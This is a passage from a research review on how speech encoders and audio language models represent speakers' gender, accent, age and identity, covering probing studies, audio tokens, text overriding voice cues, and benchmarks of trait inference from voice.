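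One model is an encoder-decoder trained for speech translation on a single corpus of talks, MuST-C. The others, ZeroSwot and Meta's SeamlessM4T, connect a speech encoder to a text translation model through an adapter. The adapter shortens the sequence of speech vectors and converts it to the text model's input format.

To read gender from these models, Fucci and colleagues built a probe that learns which parts of a recording to use. It multiplies each vector xₗ by two learned matrices to get a key kₗ and a value uₗ, and compares every key with one learned query q:

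aₗ = softmax(q·kₗ/√d)

o = Σ aₗuₗ

Here d is the length of the vectors, and the weights aₗ sum to 1 over the recording. A linear layer then predicts gender from o. An average over time would instead give every position the same weight.

The difference between the probes matters because these models hold much of the gender information near the start of the sequence. Before ZeroSwot's adapter, the attention-based probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.76 for a simple classifier on averaged vectors. The attention-based probe is also much larger, with about 2.1 million parameters if the vectors have 1,024 numbers, but its scores can't come from memorising voices because no speaker appears in both the training and test data.

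The next table compares the probe's scores with the translations. Its last two columns show how often each model chose a feminine form for words that refer to the speaker, averaged over the three languages.

| Model | Probe before adapter (macro-F1) | Probe on final speech vectors (macro-F1) | Feminine forms for women (%) | Feminine forms for men (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | No adapter | 0.95 | 78.5 | 7.8 |
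| ZeroSwot | 0.90 | 0.61 | 50.7 | 25.1 |
| SeamlessM4T | 0.68 | 0.54 | 14.3 | 9.8 |

The encoder-decoder is 71 percentage points more likely to use a feminine form when the speaker is a woman than when the speaker is a man. The difference is 26 points for ZeroSwot and only 5 for SeamlessM4T, which uses masculine forms for nearly everyone. The two models with adapters produce better translations overall, so general quality doesn't explain the encoder-decoder's advantage on gender.

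Across models and languages, the probe's score explains 99 per cent of the variation in how often the gender is correct. But the nine points form three tight clusters, one for each model, and a higher probe score goes with more accurate gender only in ZeroSwot's cluster. The correlation is therefore in effect a comparison of three models, which also differ in design and training data.

The accuracy figures include only the words that a model translated with one of the two expected forms, which were 58 to 68 per cent of the words on average. When one of the researchers checked the other Italian translations by hand, the figures changed by less than three points.

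A model can use the wrong gendered form for a word even when a probe can read the speaker's gender from its representations. In each language, the encoder-decoder used masculine forms in 33 to 38 cases where the probe had correctly identified a woman, but feminine forms in only two to four cases where the probe had correctly identified a man. For women, it translated "goalkeeper" as masculine, and "professor" as masculine right after translating "researcher" as feminine.

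Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, provide more direct evidence that the encoder-decoder uses the voice. When they replaced the encoder's output with zeros, the decoder strongly preferred masculine forms. With the recording available, it could override this preference. In Spanish, 173 of the 197 feminine forms it produced were less common in its training data than their masculine counterparts, so it wasn't simply copying the more common form of each word.

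They then altered different parts of the spectrogram and measured how this shifted the balance between the feminine and masculine forms. Masking the most influential parts, up to a fifth of the spectrogram, switched the word's gender in 37 to 47 per cent of examples, depending on the language and model. In those cases, the encoder-decoder relied more on the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract than on pitch, and used words such as "I" to connect the gendered word to the speaker.

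*The Unheard Alternative* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which masking often turned feminine forms into the masculine forms of the same words. Masculine forms changed only about 30 per cent of the time. This would make sense if masculine is the default, since there may be no male cue to remove.

Some models trained on MuST-C use the voice less well. Conti and colleagues also tested models with a different encoder design, the Conformer, and these got 39 to 50 per cent of the feminine forms right, compared with 77 to 81 per cent for the encoder-decoder.

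### Do readable groups have larger error gaps?

Gender was by far the most readable of the traits that Bourrel and colleagues probed, but on Common Voice its error gaps were smaller than those for age or accent in all three models. If separating two groups inside an encoder caused unequal recognition, gender should have had the largest gaps.

Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, found a relationship between gender and errors across 19 languages. They trained gender probes on the last layer of Whisper's encoder and calculated the relative gap in error rates:

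E = 100 × (error for women − error for men) / error for men

The correlation between the probe's score and E across the 19 languages was −0.65, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.85 to −0.28. A negative E means that Whisper makes fewer errors for women, so it tends to do relatively better for women in languages where gender is easier to read. The two groups' error rates don't necessarily become more equal, since E can fall well below zero. The languages also differ in many other ways, including how much women's speech Whisper was trained on, which OpenAI hasn't published.

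How much a trait overlaps with words in a model's representations may matter more than how easily the trait can be read. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) tested ten encoders on synthetic speech, with 24 voices reading the same 120 texts in ten styles. For each encoder, they measured the overlap between the directions that distinguish voices and those that distinguish texts. This overlap correlated at 0.93 with disparity, which they measured as how far a content probe's output moves when the voice changes to one from a different group.

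That correlation is weak evidence about recognition, because the disparity doesn't count word errors and the paper's theorem predicts that the disparity will grow with the overlap. All the voices also came from one speech synthesiser. Still, the results don't suggest that hiding the voice makes an encoder fairer. Parakeet, a speech recogniser, had the least readable voices but the largest gap between accents in how well the text could be identified from its vectors. WavLM Large had one of the highest scores for voice and the smallest gap.

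In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) trained a linear transcriber and a linear speaker identifier on every layer of several encoders. The layers that gave the best transcripts had close to the largest error gaps by age, dialect and native language, which might seem to link speech recognition itself to unfairness. For speaker identification, the best layers had the smallest gaps.

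Part of this contrast may come from measuring gaps in percentage points. If a layer transcribes everyone's speech badly, all groups have error rates near the top of the scale, so the gaps must be small. The gaps must also be small if a layer identifies nearly every speaker correctly, because all groups then have error rates near zero.

The fine-tuning results are more useful for separating readability from unfairness, because making age harder to read didn't make recognition noticeably fairer. Transcription training makes age less readable in later layers, and Herron and colleagues' study of speaker groups found that penalising speaker information in those layers made age even less readable. The layer-by-layer study found that transcription training hardly changed the error gaps, even with added objectives that encouraged speaker information in a middle layer and penalised it in a late one.

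A possible reason is that error gaps depend mostly on how widely a group's vectors for each speech sound scatter. Suppose the vectors for two sounds have averages four units apart and each sound's vectors follow a bell curve. A boundary halfway between the averages misclassifies 2.3 per cent of the vectors if the standard deviation is 1, and 9.1 per cent if it is 1.5. Two groups of speakers could have these different error rates even if their average vectors were identical, so moving one group's average towards the other's wouldn't narrow the gap.

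In *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on six encoders. If a group's sounds were in a different place but no more scattered, a sound classifier trained only on that group should work better for it. Training on a single group helped a little for some groups, mainly in early layers, but training on children didn't help even with other children's speech. In the later layers, the same groups had the worst results whichever group the classifier was trained on.

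They then measured how far each example of a sound lay from the three most similar examples by the same speaker. Children's sounds were more scattered than adults', and the classifiers most often got the most scattered sounds wrong. Scatter was similar for men and women, and accuracy was almost equal. Training with the same two speaker objectives changed neither the scatter nor the benefit of a group-specific classifier. Some of the scatter could come from the software that located each sound in the recordings, since it may work less well on children's speech.

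## Does speaker information reach the language model inside a voice assistant?

Speaker information reaches the language model in most voice assistant designs. The only exception is a cascade, where the language model receives a transcript instead of the sound of the voice. In assistants whose language model receives audio directly, probes can predict the speaker's gender from the vectors that reach it. In Gemma-4-12B, a Google model, probes also identify individual speakers almost perfectly in the early layers. Much of this information has little effect on the answers, either because the last step of the model doesn't use it or because text in the prompt outweighs it.

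### Four ways to connect a voice to a language model

| Design | What the language model receives | Example | What it can learn besides the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | A transcript | Whisper followed by Qwen2-7B | Hints in the wording and in transcription errors |
| Encoder and projector | Vectors from a speech encoder | Qwen2-Audio | Whatever the encoder's output and the projector preserve |
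| Discrete audio tokens | Code numbers from a fixed inventory | Moshi | Whatever the codes distinguish |
| Raw frames | Short pieces of waveform after one linear map | Gemma-4-12B | Nearly everything in the recording |

In a cascade, the language model can still use what speakers say about themselves, and perhaps the transcription errors typical of an accent. These hints are weak, since LLaMA predicted gender poorly from transcripts alone. The cascade's speech recogniser also computes vectors from which a probe can predict the speaker's traits, so a company that stores those vectors keeps that information even though its language model never receives them.

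Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, has an encoder derived from Whisper. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, describe its projector as a single linear map. It turns each encoder vector x, with 1,280 numbers, into a vector y with the 4,096 numbers that the language model expects:

y = Wx + b

Because y is longer than x, this step doesn't have to lose anything. If the columns of W are linearly independent, one can calculate x exactly from y:

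x = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(y − b)

Every linear probe on x then has an equivalent on y that gives the same predictions. The information such a projector passes on depends on the encoder's output, and Whisper's output still contains a good deal about the speaker. Other connectors can lose more of this information. In the speech translation models with adapters, gender was much harder to detect after the adapter than before it.

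A model that works on raw frames has no encoder in which information could be lost. Gemma-4-12B cuts the waveform into pieces of 640 samples, or 40 milliseconds, and maps each piece linearly to 3,840 numbers. The language model's 48 layers do all further processing.

### What audio tokens keep of the speaker

Tokens let a language model handle sound much as it handles text, as a sequence of entries from a fixed list. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) describes two kinds. Acoustic tokens come from a neural codec, a network that learns to compress audio and rebuild it, so they have to preserve the voice and the background noise. Semantic tokens are the cluster numbers assigned to vectors from a self-supervised encoder such as HuBERT, and are meant to capture the language content.

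The word "semantic" suggests that these tokens leave out the speaker. Zhong and colleagues avoid it because it describes what researchers assume the tokens contain. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025), a large benchmark, also argues that the division into semantic and acoustic tokens has notable limitations.

Cluster numbers can carry enough information to identify a speaker, even though each holds much less than the vector it replaces. With 1,024 clusters, each number takes 10 bits, while a HuBERT Base vector takes 24,576 bits at 32-bit precision. Ten seconds of speech produce 5,000 bits of cluster numbers, and singling out one speaker among 1,327 takes only about 10.4 bits. The numbers will reveal the speaker if the same sound tends to fall in different clusters when different people say it.

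Yeh and Tang (2024), in *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units*, tested this on HuBERT's layers 4 and 9. They trained a version of ECAPA-TDNN for speaker verification on the original vectors, on the cluster centres that replace them, and on the residuals (each original vector minus its cluster centre). They also measured how well a small network recognised speech sounds from each. The figures are percentage error rates.

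| Input | Speaker verification, layer 4 | Speaker verification, layer 9 | Speech sounds, layer 4 | Speech sounds, layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 4.4 | 6.5 | 11.6 | 7.3 |
| One cluster per frame | 18.8 | 21.5 | 29.8 | 23.4 |
| Residual | 5.5 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 8.3 |
| Eight codes per frame | 9.9 | 12.8 | 22.5 | 14.8 |

Clustering makes speakers much harder to tell apart, but the error rate of about 20 per cent is still far below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Clustering also makes speech sounds harder to recognise. The residual is nearly as good as the original vector for both tasks, so it holds information about the sounds as well as the speaker, and clustering has not separated the two.

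The last row uses residual quantisation, which clusters the vector, then clusters what is left over, and so on until each frame has eight codes. The extra codes restore information about both the speaker and the words. When Yeh and Tang also fine-tuned the code inventories for layer 4, the verification error fell to 5.9 per cent.

These error rates probably overstate how much speaker information the clusters lose. Yeh and Tang trained their verification network for only ten epochs with a simpler loss than usual, and its error rate was 13.2 per cent even on plain spectrograms. Fully trained networks of the same family get about 1 per cent on similar input. Yeh and Tang treat their results as a lower bound on how much speaker information is present.

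Neural codecs keep more. Liang, Li and Lee (2026), in *Text-Independent Speaker Verification Using Discrete Audio Tokens*, studied EnCodec, which describes each frame with up to 32 codes in the same residual scheme. They trained ECAPA-TDNN on three inputs and compared its verification errors:

- filterbanks from the original recording: 2.21 per cent
- filterbanks from the audio that EnCodec rebuilds: 2.57 per cent
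- EnCodec's tokens: 3.38 per cent

EnCodec computes the rebuilt audio from the tokens alone, so the tokens must contain at least as much information about the speaker as that audio does. The higher error from the tokens therefore shows that the network has trouble extracting the information. Liang and colleagues confirmed this by training the token network to produce the same speaker vectors as the filterbank network, alongside its usual task. The error fell to 2.25 per cent, almost as low as the error on the original recordings.

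They then trained on a larger corpus and varied the number of codes. The last column gives results for pairs of speakers who share gender and nationality.

| Bitrate (kilobits per second) | Error on the standard list (%) | Error on similar voices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.24 | 18.37 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 6.96 |
| 6 | 1.53 | 3.56 |
| 12 | 1.15 | 2.62 |
| 24 | 1.05 | 2.39 |
| Filterbanks, no codec | 0.86 | 2.06 |

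At 24 kilobits per second, the tokens are nearly as good as filterbanks. At 1.5 kilobits per second, EnCodec has only two codes per frame, and the network confuses similar voices in almost a fifth of cases. The lower rates may matter more for assistants, since a language model that also generates speech has to predict the codes, and fewer codes are easier to predict.

The training objective also affects what information tokens keep. In *DSA-Tokenizer* (2026), CosyVoice2's single-codebook tokenizer, trained with transcripts, kept mainly the content. WavTokenizer, trained to reconstruct audio, kept more information about the speaker and much less about the words. The paper's own tokenizer produces separate semantic and acoustic streams. A classifier identified the speaker 23.65 per cent of the time from the acoustic stream and 2.35 per cent from the semantic stream.

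Some codecs store different amounts of speaker information at different levels of their codes. *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs* (2025) plots the codec SpeechTokenizer's representations of recordings from 24 speakers. The recordings barely group by speaker at the first level, group clearly at the fourth, and still group visibly at the last. An assistant that used only the first level would receive much less information about the voice, although a probe could still detect speaker identity where the plot shows no clear groups.

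*DC-Spin* (2024) is designed to keep speaker information out of the tokens from the start. Its training method, Spin, randomly changes a recording's pitch and resonances so that it sounds like someone else, then trains the model to give both versions matching codes.

### Identity inside Gemma-4-12B

Gemma has no speech encoder, so probes on its language model can track speaker information almost from the waveform onwards. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) used the base version, without instruction training. They gave it audio from the training part of TIMIT (ten sentences from each of 462 American speakers) with no text prompt. For the speaker traits, they averaged the vectors over all audio positions and trained a linear probe at each layer.

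| Trait | Baseline | Best score | Layer 24 | Layer 48 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker identity (accuracy) | 0.2% | 99.7% (layer 6) | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Gender (macro-F1) | 0.41 | 0.998 (layer 8) | Above 0.94 | 0.998 |
| Dialect region, 8 classes (macro-F1) | 0.035 | 0.25 (layer 10) | Not given | Not given |

The language model processes the speech itself, which an encoder would do in other systems. A probe on single frames can't predict pitch at all at the language model's input, but by layer 4 it explains 93 per cent of the variation. The initial linear map couldn't have made pitch readable in this way, because turning a waveform upside down reverses the sign of every linear measurement of it (apart from any constant) but leaves the pitch unchanged.

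The speaker identity score stays close to its peak from layer 3 to layer 8, then falls to roughly chance by the last layer. The 99.7 per cent is a closed-set score, so it applies only to known speakers, but Rahul and colleagues kept the training and test speakers separate for gender and dialect.

The gender results contain a small inconsistency. The text gives a score of 0.998 for both layer 8 and layer 48, but in the table of near-peak layers, the unbroken range with at least 95 per cent of the best score ends at layer 33. Unless one of these figures is wrong, the score falls below that threshold after layer 33 and returns to 0.998 by layer 48.

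Probes recover dialect only weakly. The 0.035 baseline comes from always choosing the most common region, which gives a very low macro-F1. Uniform random guessing among the eight regions would score about 0.12, and the best probe scores roughly twice that. TIMIT's regions are broad and overlapping, and each recording is a single sentence, so even a model that represents accent well might not score much higher.

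### Why a low score in the last layer doesn't mean the information was unavailable

The fall to 0.4 per cent might suggest that Gemma discards the speaker's identity before it could affect an answer. The architecture gives a reason to doubt this. When a user asks a question after a recording, the words of the question and the answer occupy later positions in the sequence. At each layer, attention lets a text position i collect information from the earlier positions j:

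oᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the vector that the layer below outputs at position j, V is a learned matrix, and the weights aᵢⱼ determine how much each position contributes. A text position at layer 7 therefore uses the audio vectors from layer 6, where identity is most readable. If it weighted all audio positions equally, the result would be the same average that the probe used, multiplied by V.

Text positions cannot use the audio vectors that leave layer 48, the last layer, because no later layer can pass information from them to the text. These vectors are used only to predict the next token at their own positions, so they are a poor place to look for what a text position could have used.

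This is an inference from the way such models work. Rahul and colleagues measured only audio positions and gave the model no text, so their results don't show whether text positions pick up the speaker's identity. The scores for speech sounds support the inference, though. A probe reads those sounds best at layer 11, with a macro-F1 of 0.65, and the score falls to 0.08 at the last layer. Gemma needs the sounds to understand what someone said, so it must have had access to them even though they fade from late audio positions.

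### When the answer step misses the sound

Other experiments follow information about sound as far as the position where the answer begins. Jo and colleagues connected several audio encoders to the same language model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a small Transformer as the projector. They trained the projector on transcription, emotion recognition and descriptions of everyday sounds, and kept the encoder and language model frozen.

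The ratio of the distance between speakers to the distance between sentences stays fairly stable through the system. For Whisper-small, it rises from 0.841 at the encoder's output to 0.897 at the language model's output. For DAC-VAE, the audio compressor, it falls from 0.978 to 0.882, so DAC-VAE's stronger initial emphasis on the voice is gone by the language model's output.

The rise in the ratio for Whisper doesn't necessarily mean that the vectors gained speaker information. For example, if the distance between speakers falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the distance between sentences falls from 0.24 to 0.11, the ratio rises from 0.83 to 0.91 even though the speakers are now closer together. The ratio also can't separate identity from gender, because the recordings come from only one man and one woman.

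Jo and colleagues found large gaps between the accuracy of probes and the accuracy of the language model's answers in multiple-choice tests. With Whisper-small, a probe on the encoder recognised the type of musical instrument in 97 per cent of clips, while the language model chose the right answer in 14 per cent. The gap was much smaller for emotion in acted conversations, where the probe scored 69 per cent and the language model 58 per cent. Replacing Whisper-small with any of three encoders trained to rebuild audio lowered the average macro-F1 for emotion from 0.46 to 0.40 or less.

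To find the cause, they examined the model's last step, the readout. The model gives each token k in its vocabulary a score

sₖ = wₖ · h

where h is the final vector at the position just before the answer and wₖ is a learned row of 2,560 numbers for that token. Jo and colleagues retrained only the rows for the answer letters, such as A and B, which meant changing between 10,000 and 26,000 numbers per task. On examples held back from this training, accuracy rose by 30 to 42 percentage points on average, depending on the encoder. Adapting the inside of the language model had much less effect on emotion recognition, changing macro-F1 by less than 0.02 in either direction.

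Because h doesn't change, retraining these rows amounts to training a linear classifier at the position where the answer starts. Its success shows that information about the sound had moved from the audio positions to a text position, as assumed in the argument about Gemma, and that the original rows were a poor match for that information. Part of the gain comes from extra training on labelled examples of each task, as with any probe.

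None of the six tasks in this test involved a speaker trait, and the gap varied widely between tasks. The readout might therefore be the obstacle for accent or age in some assistants, but these results can't show that it is.

### When text contradicts the voice

Even when a model can normally name a speaker's trait from audio, it may follow contradictory text in the prompt instead. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, gave audio language models recordings with a written claim about the speaker. To create a conflict, they might describe a woman's voice as an adult male's, then ask for the speaker's gender and warn that the description may not match the audio. They call this a test of "speaker identity", but the only labels are male and female.

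Gender information clearly reaches the language model in Qwen2-Audio. A linear probe, tested on speakers who were not in its training data, predicted gender with an accuracy of 1.000 from layer 13 of the encoder onwards, and gender was still readable after the projector. The recordings are acted performances, and gender is easy to read even from much noisier speech, so the perfect score is less impressive.

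Banerjee and colleagues then used attribution patching to estimate how much each part of the model contributed to its choice. The method approximates what would happen if one internal value a took the value a′ that it has for a contrasting input:

change in m ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The value m measures how strongly the model favours one answer over the other. Text contributed 3.29 and audio 0.18, a ratio of about 18 to 1. The most influential fifth of the components reproduced all of the full model's behaviour, which suggests that the estimate identified the important ones.

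The ratio describes cases where a written claim contradicts the voice, not the weight Qwen2-Audio gives to voices in general. Without a written claim about the speaker's gender, the model named it correctly in 98.7 per cent of recordings. When the claim contradicted the voice, the model followed the claim in 94.9 per cent of the trials that Banerjee and colleagues compared across models. DeSTA2.5, another audio language model, was just as accurate from the voice alone and followed the false claim more often, in 98.5 per cent of trials.

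In the parallel test with emotions, multiplying the audio vectors by up to five left the model just as likely to follow the text. At a factor of five, its accuracy on a control test fell from 100 to 10 per cent.

Reducing the influence of the text worked better. As the model generated free-form answers, Banerjee and colleagues stopped each new word from attending to the written claim in layers 10 to 21. The share of descriptions giving the false gender fell from 100 to 43 per cent, and the share giving the gender of the voice rose from zero to 57 per cent. The test was small, and the 95 per cent interval for the 43 per cent figure runs from 27 to 61 per cent. Still, the model couldn't have started naming the right gender if the information had been missing.

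In multiple-choice tests, blocking access to the claim only at the position that produces the answer had almost no effect, but blocking it at every position after the claim raised the share of answers that matched the voice from 7 to 72 per cent. By the time the model answers, the positions of the question and options already contain information from the claim, so the answer position can get it from them.

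The attribution results also fit the argument about Gemma. In Qwen2-Audio's language model, the influence of the audio positions peaked at layer 9 and fell to 0.5 per cent in the later layers, as one would expect if the text positions receive the relevant audio information early.

### Speaking style as a comparison

The same person can whisper, laugh or sound sad, so speaking style isn't a speaker trait. But like gender or accent, it is mostly absent from the transcript, which makes it a useful comparison. Koduru and colleagues used recordings of four speakers reading the same sentences in seven styles. They trained linear probes on three speakers and tested them on the fourth. They then gave each model an open-ended prompt to describe the tone and sorted the answers into categories by keyword.

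| Model | Best probe in the late encoder (%) | Correct descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85 | 53.7 |
| Chroma-4B | 85 | 22.6 |

Guessing would be right 14.3 per cent of the time. In Qwen2-Audio, the probe's accuracy stayed at 78 to 80 per cent from the projector to the last layer of the language model, yet the model's descriptions were barely better than chance. In Qwen2.5-Omni, which can also generate speech, the probe's accuracy fell from 81 to 74 per cent through the language model, but the model's descriptions were far more accurate. Qwen2-Audio therefore made less use of information about style, even though it preserved more of it in readable form.

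Koduru and colleagues also compared how strongly the descriptions depended on the words and on the style, with the ratio

L = NMI(description, words) / [NMI(description, words) + NMI(description, style)]

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much one label reveals about another on a scale from 0 to 1. A ratio near 1 means the description follows the words. Qwen2-Audio scored 0.977 and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.272. The measure is biased towards words because there are many more sentences than styles. Grouping the sentences into seven topics to correct for this lowered the scores to 0.787 and 0.020, which are still far apart.

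The researchers attribute the difference to Qwen2.5-Omni's training to produce speech, for which tone matters. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two models that also differ in their projectors and language models. Some of the gap between probes and descriptions also comes from vocabulary. Qwen2.5-Omni described one sad recording as "sleepy", which counted as an error although the word evidently reflected something about the delivery. The probe, by contrast, was trained on the same labels the researchers used to test it.

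### Audio language models that behave like cascades

A model that receives the whole recording may still answer most questions as if it had only a transcript. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared audio language models with cascades in which Whisper transcribed the speech for the same underlying language model. Using the same language model matters because two different ones would disagree on some questions even if both received identical text.

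Billa measured how often the two systems gave the same answer to the same question, using Cohen's κ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of matching answers and pₑ the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| Task | Ultravox and its cascade | Qwen2-Audio and its cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying news by topic | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.75 | 0.54 |
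| Emotion in television dialogue | 0.52 | 0.30 |

Ultravox, an open audio language model built on Llama 3.1, performs nearly the same as its cascade on news topics. When both got a topic wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time. Qwen2-Audio differs more from a cascade, but it was less accurate on emotion, at 43.6 per cent compared with 51.8 per cent for a cascade with a newer language model.

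Billa also found words from the transcript inside the models, using a method called the logit lens. It applies the model's final readout to the vectors at an earlier layer to see which words they would produce. In Ultravox, 34 per cent of the words obtained this way at layer 31 appeared in the true transcript, up from almost none in the first 12 layers. When a separate copy of Llama was given these words, it reproduced Ultravox's decisions about news topics, but not its decisions about sentiment or emotion.

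A further experiment removed directions from the vectors during processing. Removing the directions that predict the text reduced accuracy to almost zero on every task, and Billa concludes that the models need an internal representation of the text. The conclusion is reasonable, but near-zero accuracy on a two-way choice is far below chance, so the models must have stopped giving valid answers. The removal therefore damaged more than their representation of the text.

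Removing the directions for pitch and energy lowered Ultravox's accuracy on emotion by only 3.1 points. Qwen2-Audio's fell by 18.0 points, which Billa interprets as a sign that the model makes some use of these cues. But removing a larger set of random directions lowered its accuracy by 24.4 points, so its emotion answers may simply be easy to disrupt.

Billa tested no speaker traits. Close agreement with a cascade on news topics also can't show that the voice is missing, since the transcript already contains everything needed for the answer. The relevant quantity is what the audio A adds to the transcript T for a particular label Y:

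ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where I is the mutual information, measured in bits. For a news topic, ΔI is close to zero. For the speaker's gender, it is close to the maximum of one bit, because the voice nearly settles the matter and the words reveal little. A model could therefore match its cascade on every topic and still have what it needs to answer a question about the speaker. At least one strong cue to gender does survive in both models. At layer 31, linear probes still explained 31 per cent of the variation in pitch in Ultravox and 48 per cent in Qwen2-Audio.

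## Can voice assistants state a speaker's traits when asked?

Most recent audio language models identify a speaker's gender correctly about nine times in ten. They are much less reliable on accent and age, and there is only weak evidence that they can infer income or education from a voice. They are also poor at telling whether two recordings come from the same person, unless developers train them for it or give them the output of a speaker-recognition network.

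### Thirteen models and eight traits

*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test, questioning 13 models about 22,064 clips, most of them from public lectures. A software agent profiled each lecturer from official biographies and public records. The researchers kept only traits that these sources stated outright, and people checked the result. Weight labels came from a separate corpus of 345 speakers, some age labels from VoxCeleb2, and health labels from a collection of coughs, laughs and sighs.

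The prompt gives the model the role of a forensic voice profiler, with instructions to ignore the meaning of the words and give its best guess. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether the answer is a refusal and, if not, whether it matches the label. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so a refusal counts as an error.

The chance levels in the table are for groups of equal size, and the number of groups comes from the paper's examples. The average covers the nine models that the paper lists as open, which mostly answered the questions.

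| Trait | Groups | Chance (%) | Average of nine open models (%) | Best of all 13 models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 50 | 92.89 | 96.44 (MERaLION) |
| Age | 4 | 25 | 30.51 | 50.32 (MiniCPM-o-2.6) |
| Accent | 7 | 14 | 25.90 | 54.05 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Education | 4 | 25 | 14.52 | 58.25 (Qwen3-Omni-Flash) |
| Income | 3 | 33 | 25.87 | 61.19 (Qwen3-Omni-Flash) |
| Social stratum | 3 | 33 | 26.63 | 47.16 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
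| Weight | 4 | 25 | 25.02 | 43.77 (Phi-4-Multimodal) |
| Health | 2 | 50 | 42.94 | 49.60 (MERaLION) |

Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that inference from audio beats random guessing by 46.4 per cent. That figure equals the gap between the best model and chance on gender alone (96.44 minus 50). The average open model is at or below chance on five of the eight traits. On health, none of the 13 models reached 50 per cent.

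### Gender, age and accent

Eight of the nine open models scored between 89 and 97 per cent on gender, and the ninth, Phi-4-Multimodal, scored 79 per cent.

The age scores depend heavily on the judge, because the models could give a range of years, while the labels are groups such as "senior adult" and "the elderly". The paper's examples of successes include the same answer, 50 to 60 years, for a speaker from each of these two groups. A judge that is too strict could distort the scores as much as one that is too lenient. Qwen-Omni-Turbo almost never refused, but it was right only 4.86 per cent of the time. Choosing among four equal groups at random would give the right answer 25 per cent of the time, so many of the model's answers probably fitted no group.

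Fixed answer options avoid this problem. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether a speaker sounded like a child, a middle-aged adult or an older adult, and whether the accent was native or non-native.

| Listener | Age, 3 options (%) | Accent, 2 options (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 30.5 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 59.0 | 82.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.5 | 87.5 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 76.0 | 90.0 |
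| Human listeners | 95.0 | 98.5 |

Kimi-Audio scores close to chance on both questions, while the two Gemini models, the newest in the comparison, score highest. These scores probably overstate the models' ability, because most of the voices are synthetic and the researchers chose them for clear cues.

A model that can name a speaker's trait when asked may still ignore it otherwise. Qwen3-Omni recognised 90 per cent of the children when asked whether a voice belonged to a child or an adult. When the same voices asked for something risky, such as how to use a power drill, it took the speaker's age into account in 0.5 per cent of its replies, even though its instructions included a note that the speaker might matter. Kimi-Audio recognised 1.3 per cent of the children, so it must have answered "adult" almost every time. The clips in this check were apparently all of children, so we don't know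 how often the better models mistake adults for children.

Accent is harder in HearSay, with seven groups such as Slavic, Arabic and South Asian. The open models average about 12 points above chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores nearly 40 above. In the paper's examples, the model responses quote words such as "Stella", "slabs" and "snack", which match the passage that every speaker reads in the Speech Accent Archive. If the accent clips come from there, the wording can't reveal the accent, so these scores should reflect pronunciation. However, the archive is public, and some models may have been trained on its recordings.

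Models also mention accents without being asked about them directly. In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked six models to describe the speakers in pairs of celebrity recordings and then compare the recordings. Four models, from the Qwen, Gemini and GPT-4o families, usually named an accent, and it matched the speaker's nationality in 75 to 85 per cent of those cases. Always answering "American" would match the nationality of about 64 per cent of the speakers. GPT-4o-Audio, which refused to answer most of HearSay's direct questions about gender, named the speaker's gender in over 99 per cent of these comparisons.

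### Can a model hear income or education?

Qwen3-Omni-Flash's scores of 61.19 per cent on income and 58.25 per cent on education look impressive next to chance. Whether they reflect the voice depends on how well a model could do without hearing it. If its answers are unrelated to the speaker, its expected accuracy is

A = Σ pₖqₖ

where pₖ is the share of clips with label k and qₖ is the share of answers that name k. With K groups of equal size, A is 1/K whatever the model's favourite answer. With unequal groups, A can be as high as the majority baseline.

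A check with empty audio by Wang, Lin and colleagues casts doubt on their result of 61.19 per cent on three income groups, which would be strong evidence if the groups were as well balanced as they say. They asked each model the same questions with no sound, took its most common answer, and measured how often it gave that answer to real clips. MERaLION and Kimi-Audio answered in almost the same proportions either way, and the researchers attribute such models' income answers to habit.

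But MERaLION has the second-highest income score, 51.74 per cent. If its answers don't depend on the voice, the largest income group must contain at least that share of the clips. Always naming that group would then score at least as well as MERaLION, and Qwen3-Omni-Flash's lead over a constant answer would be at most nine points, not 28. This reasoning is inconclusive because similar overall proportions don't prove that each answer is independent of the speaker, and a lenient judge might accept "middle to high income" for two different groups.

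Qwen3-Omni-Flash changed its answers when given real audio, and Wang, Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that it uses acoustic evidence. The change shows that something in the recording affects the answers, but that could be the voice, the words, the room or the formal style of a lecture. The comparison is plotted by model, so it doesn't establish that the change improved the answers on income or education in particular.

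The same model scored only 8.02 per cent on social stratum, which is a further reason for doubt, because a model that could infer income from a voice should also infer social class with some accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues retested five of the traits on HearSay clips with a different set of models and found similar contradictions. Their accuracy figures count only the questions that a model answered.

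| Model | Education (%) | Income (%) | Social stratum (%) |
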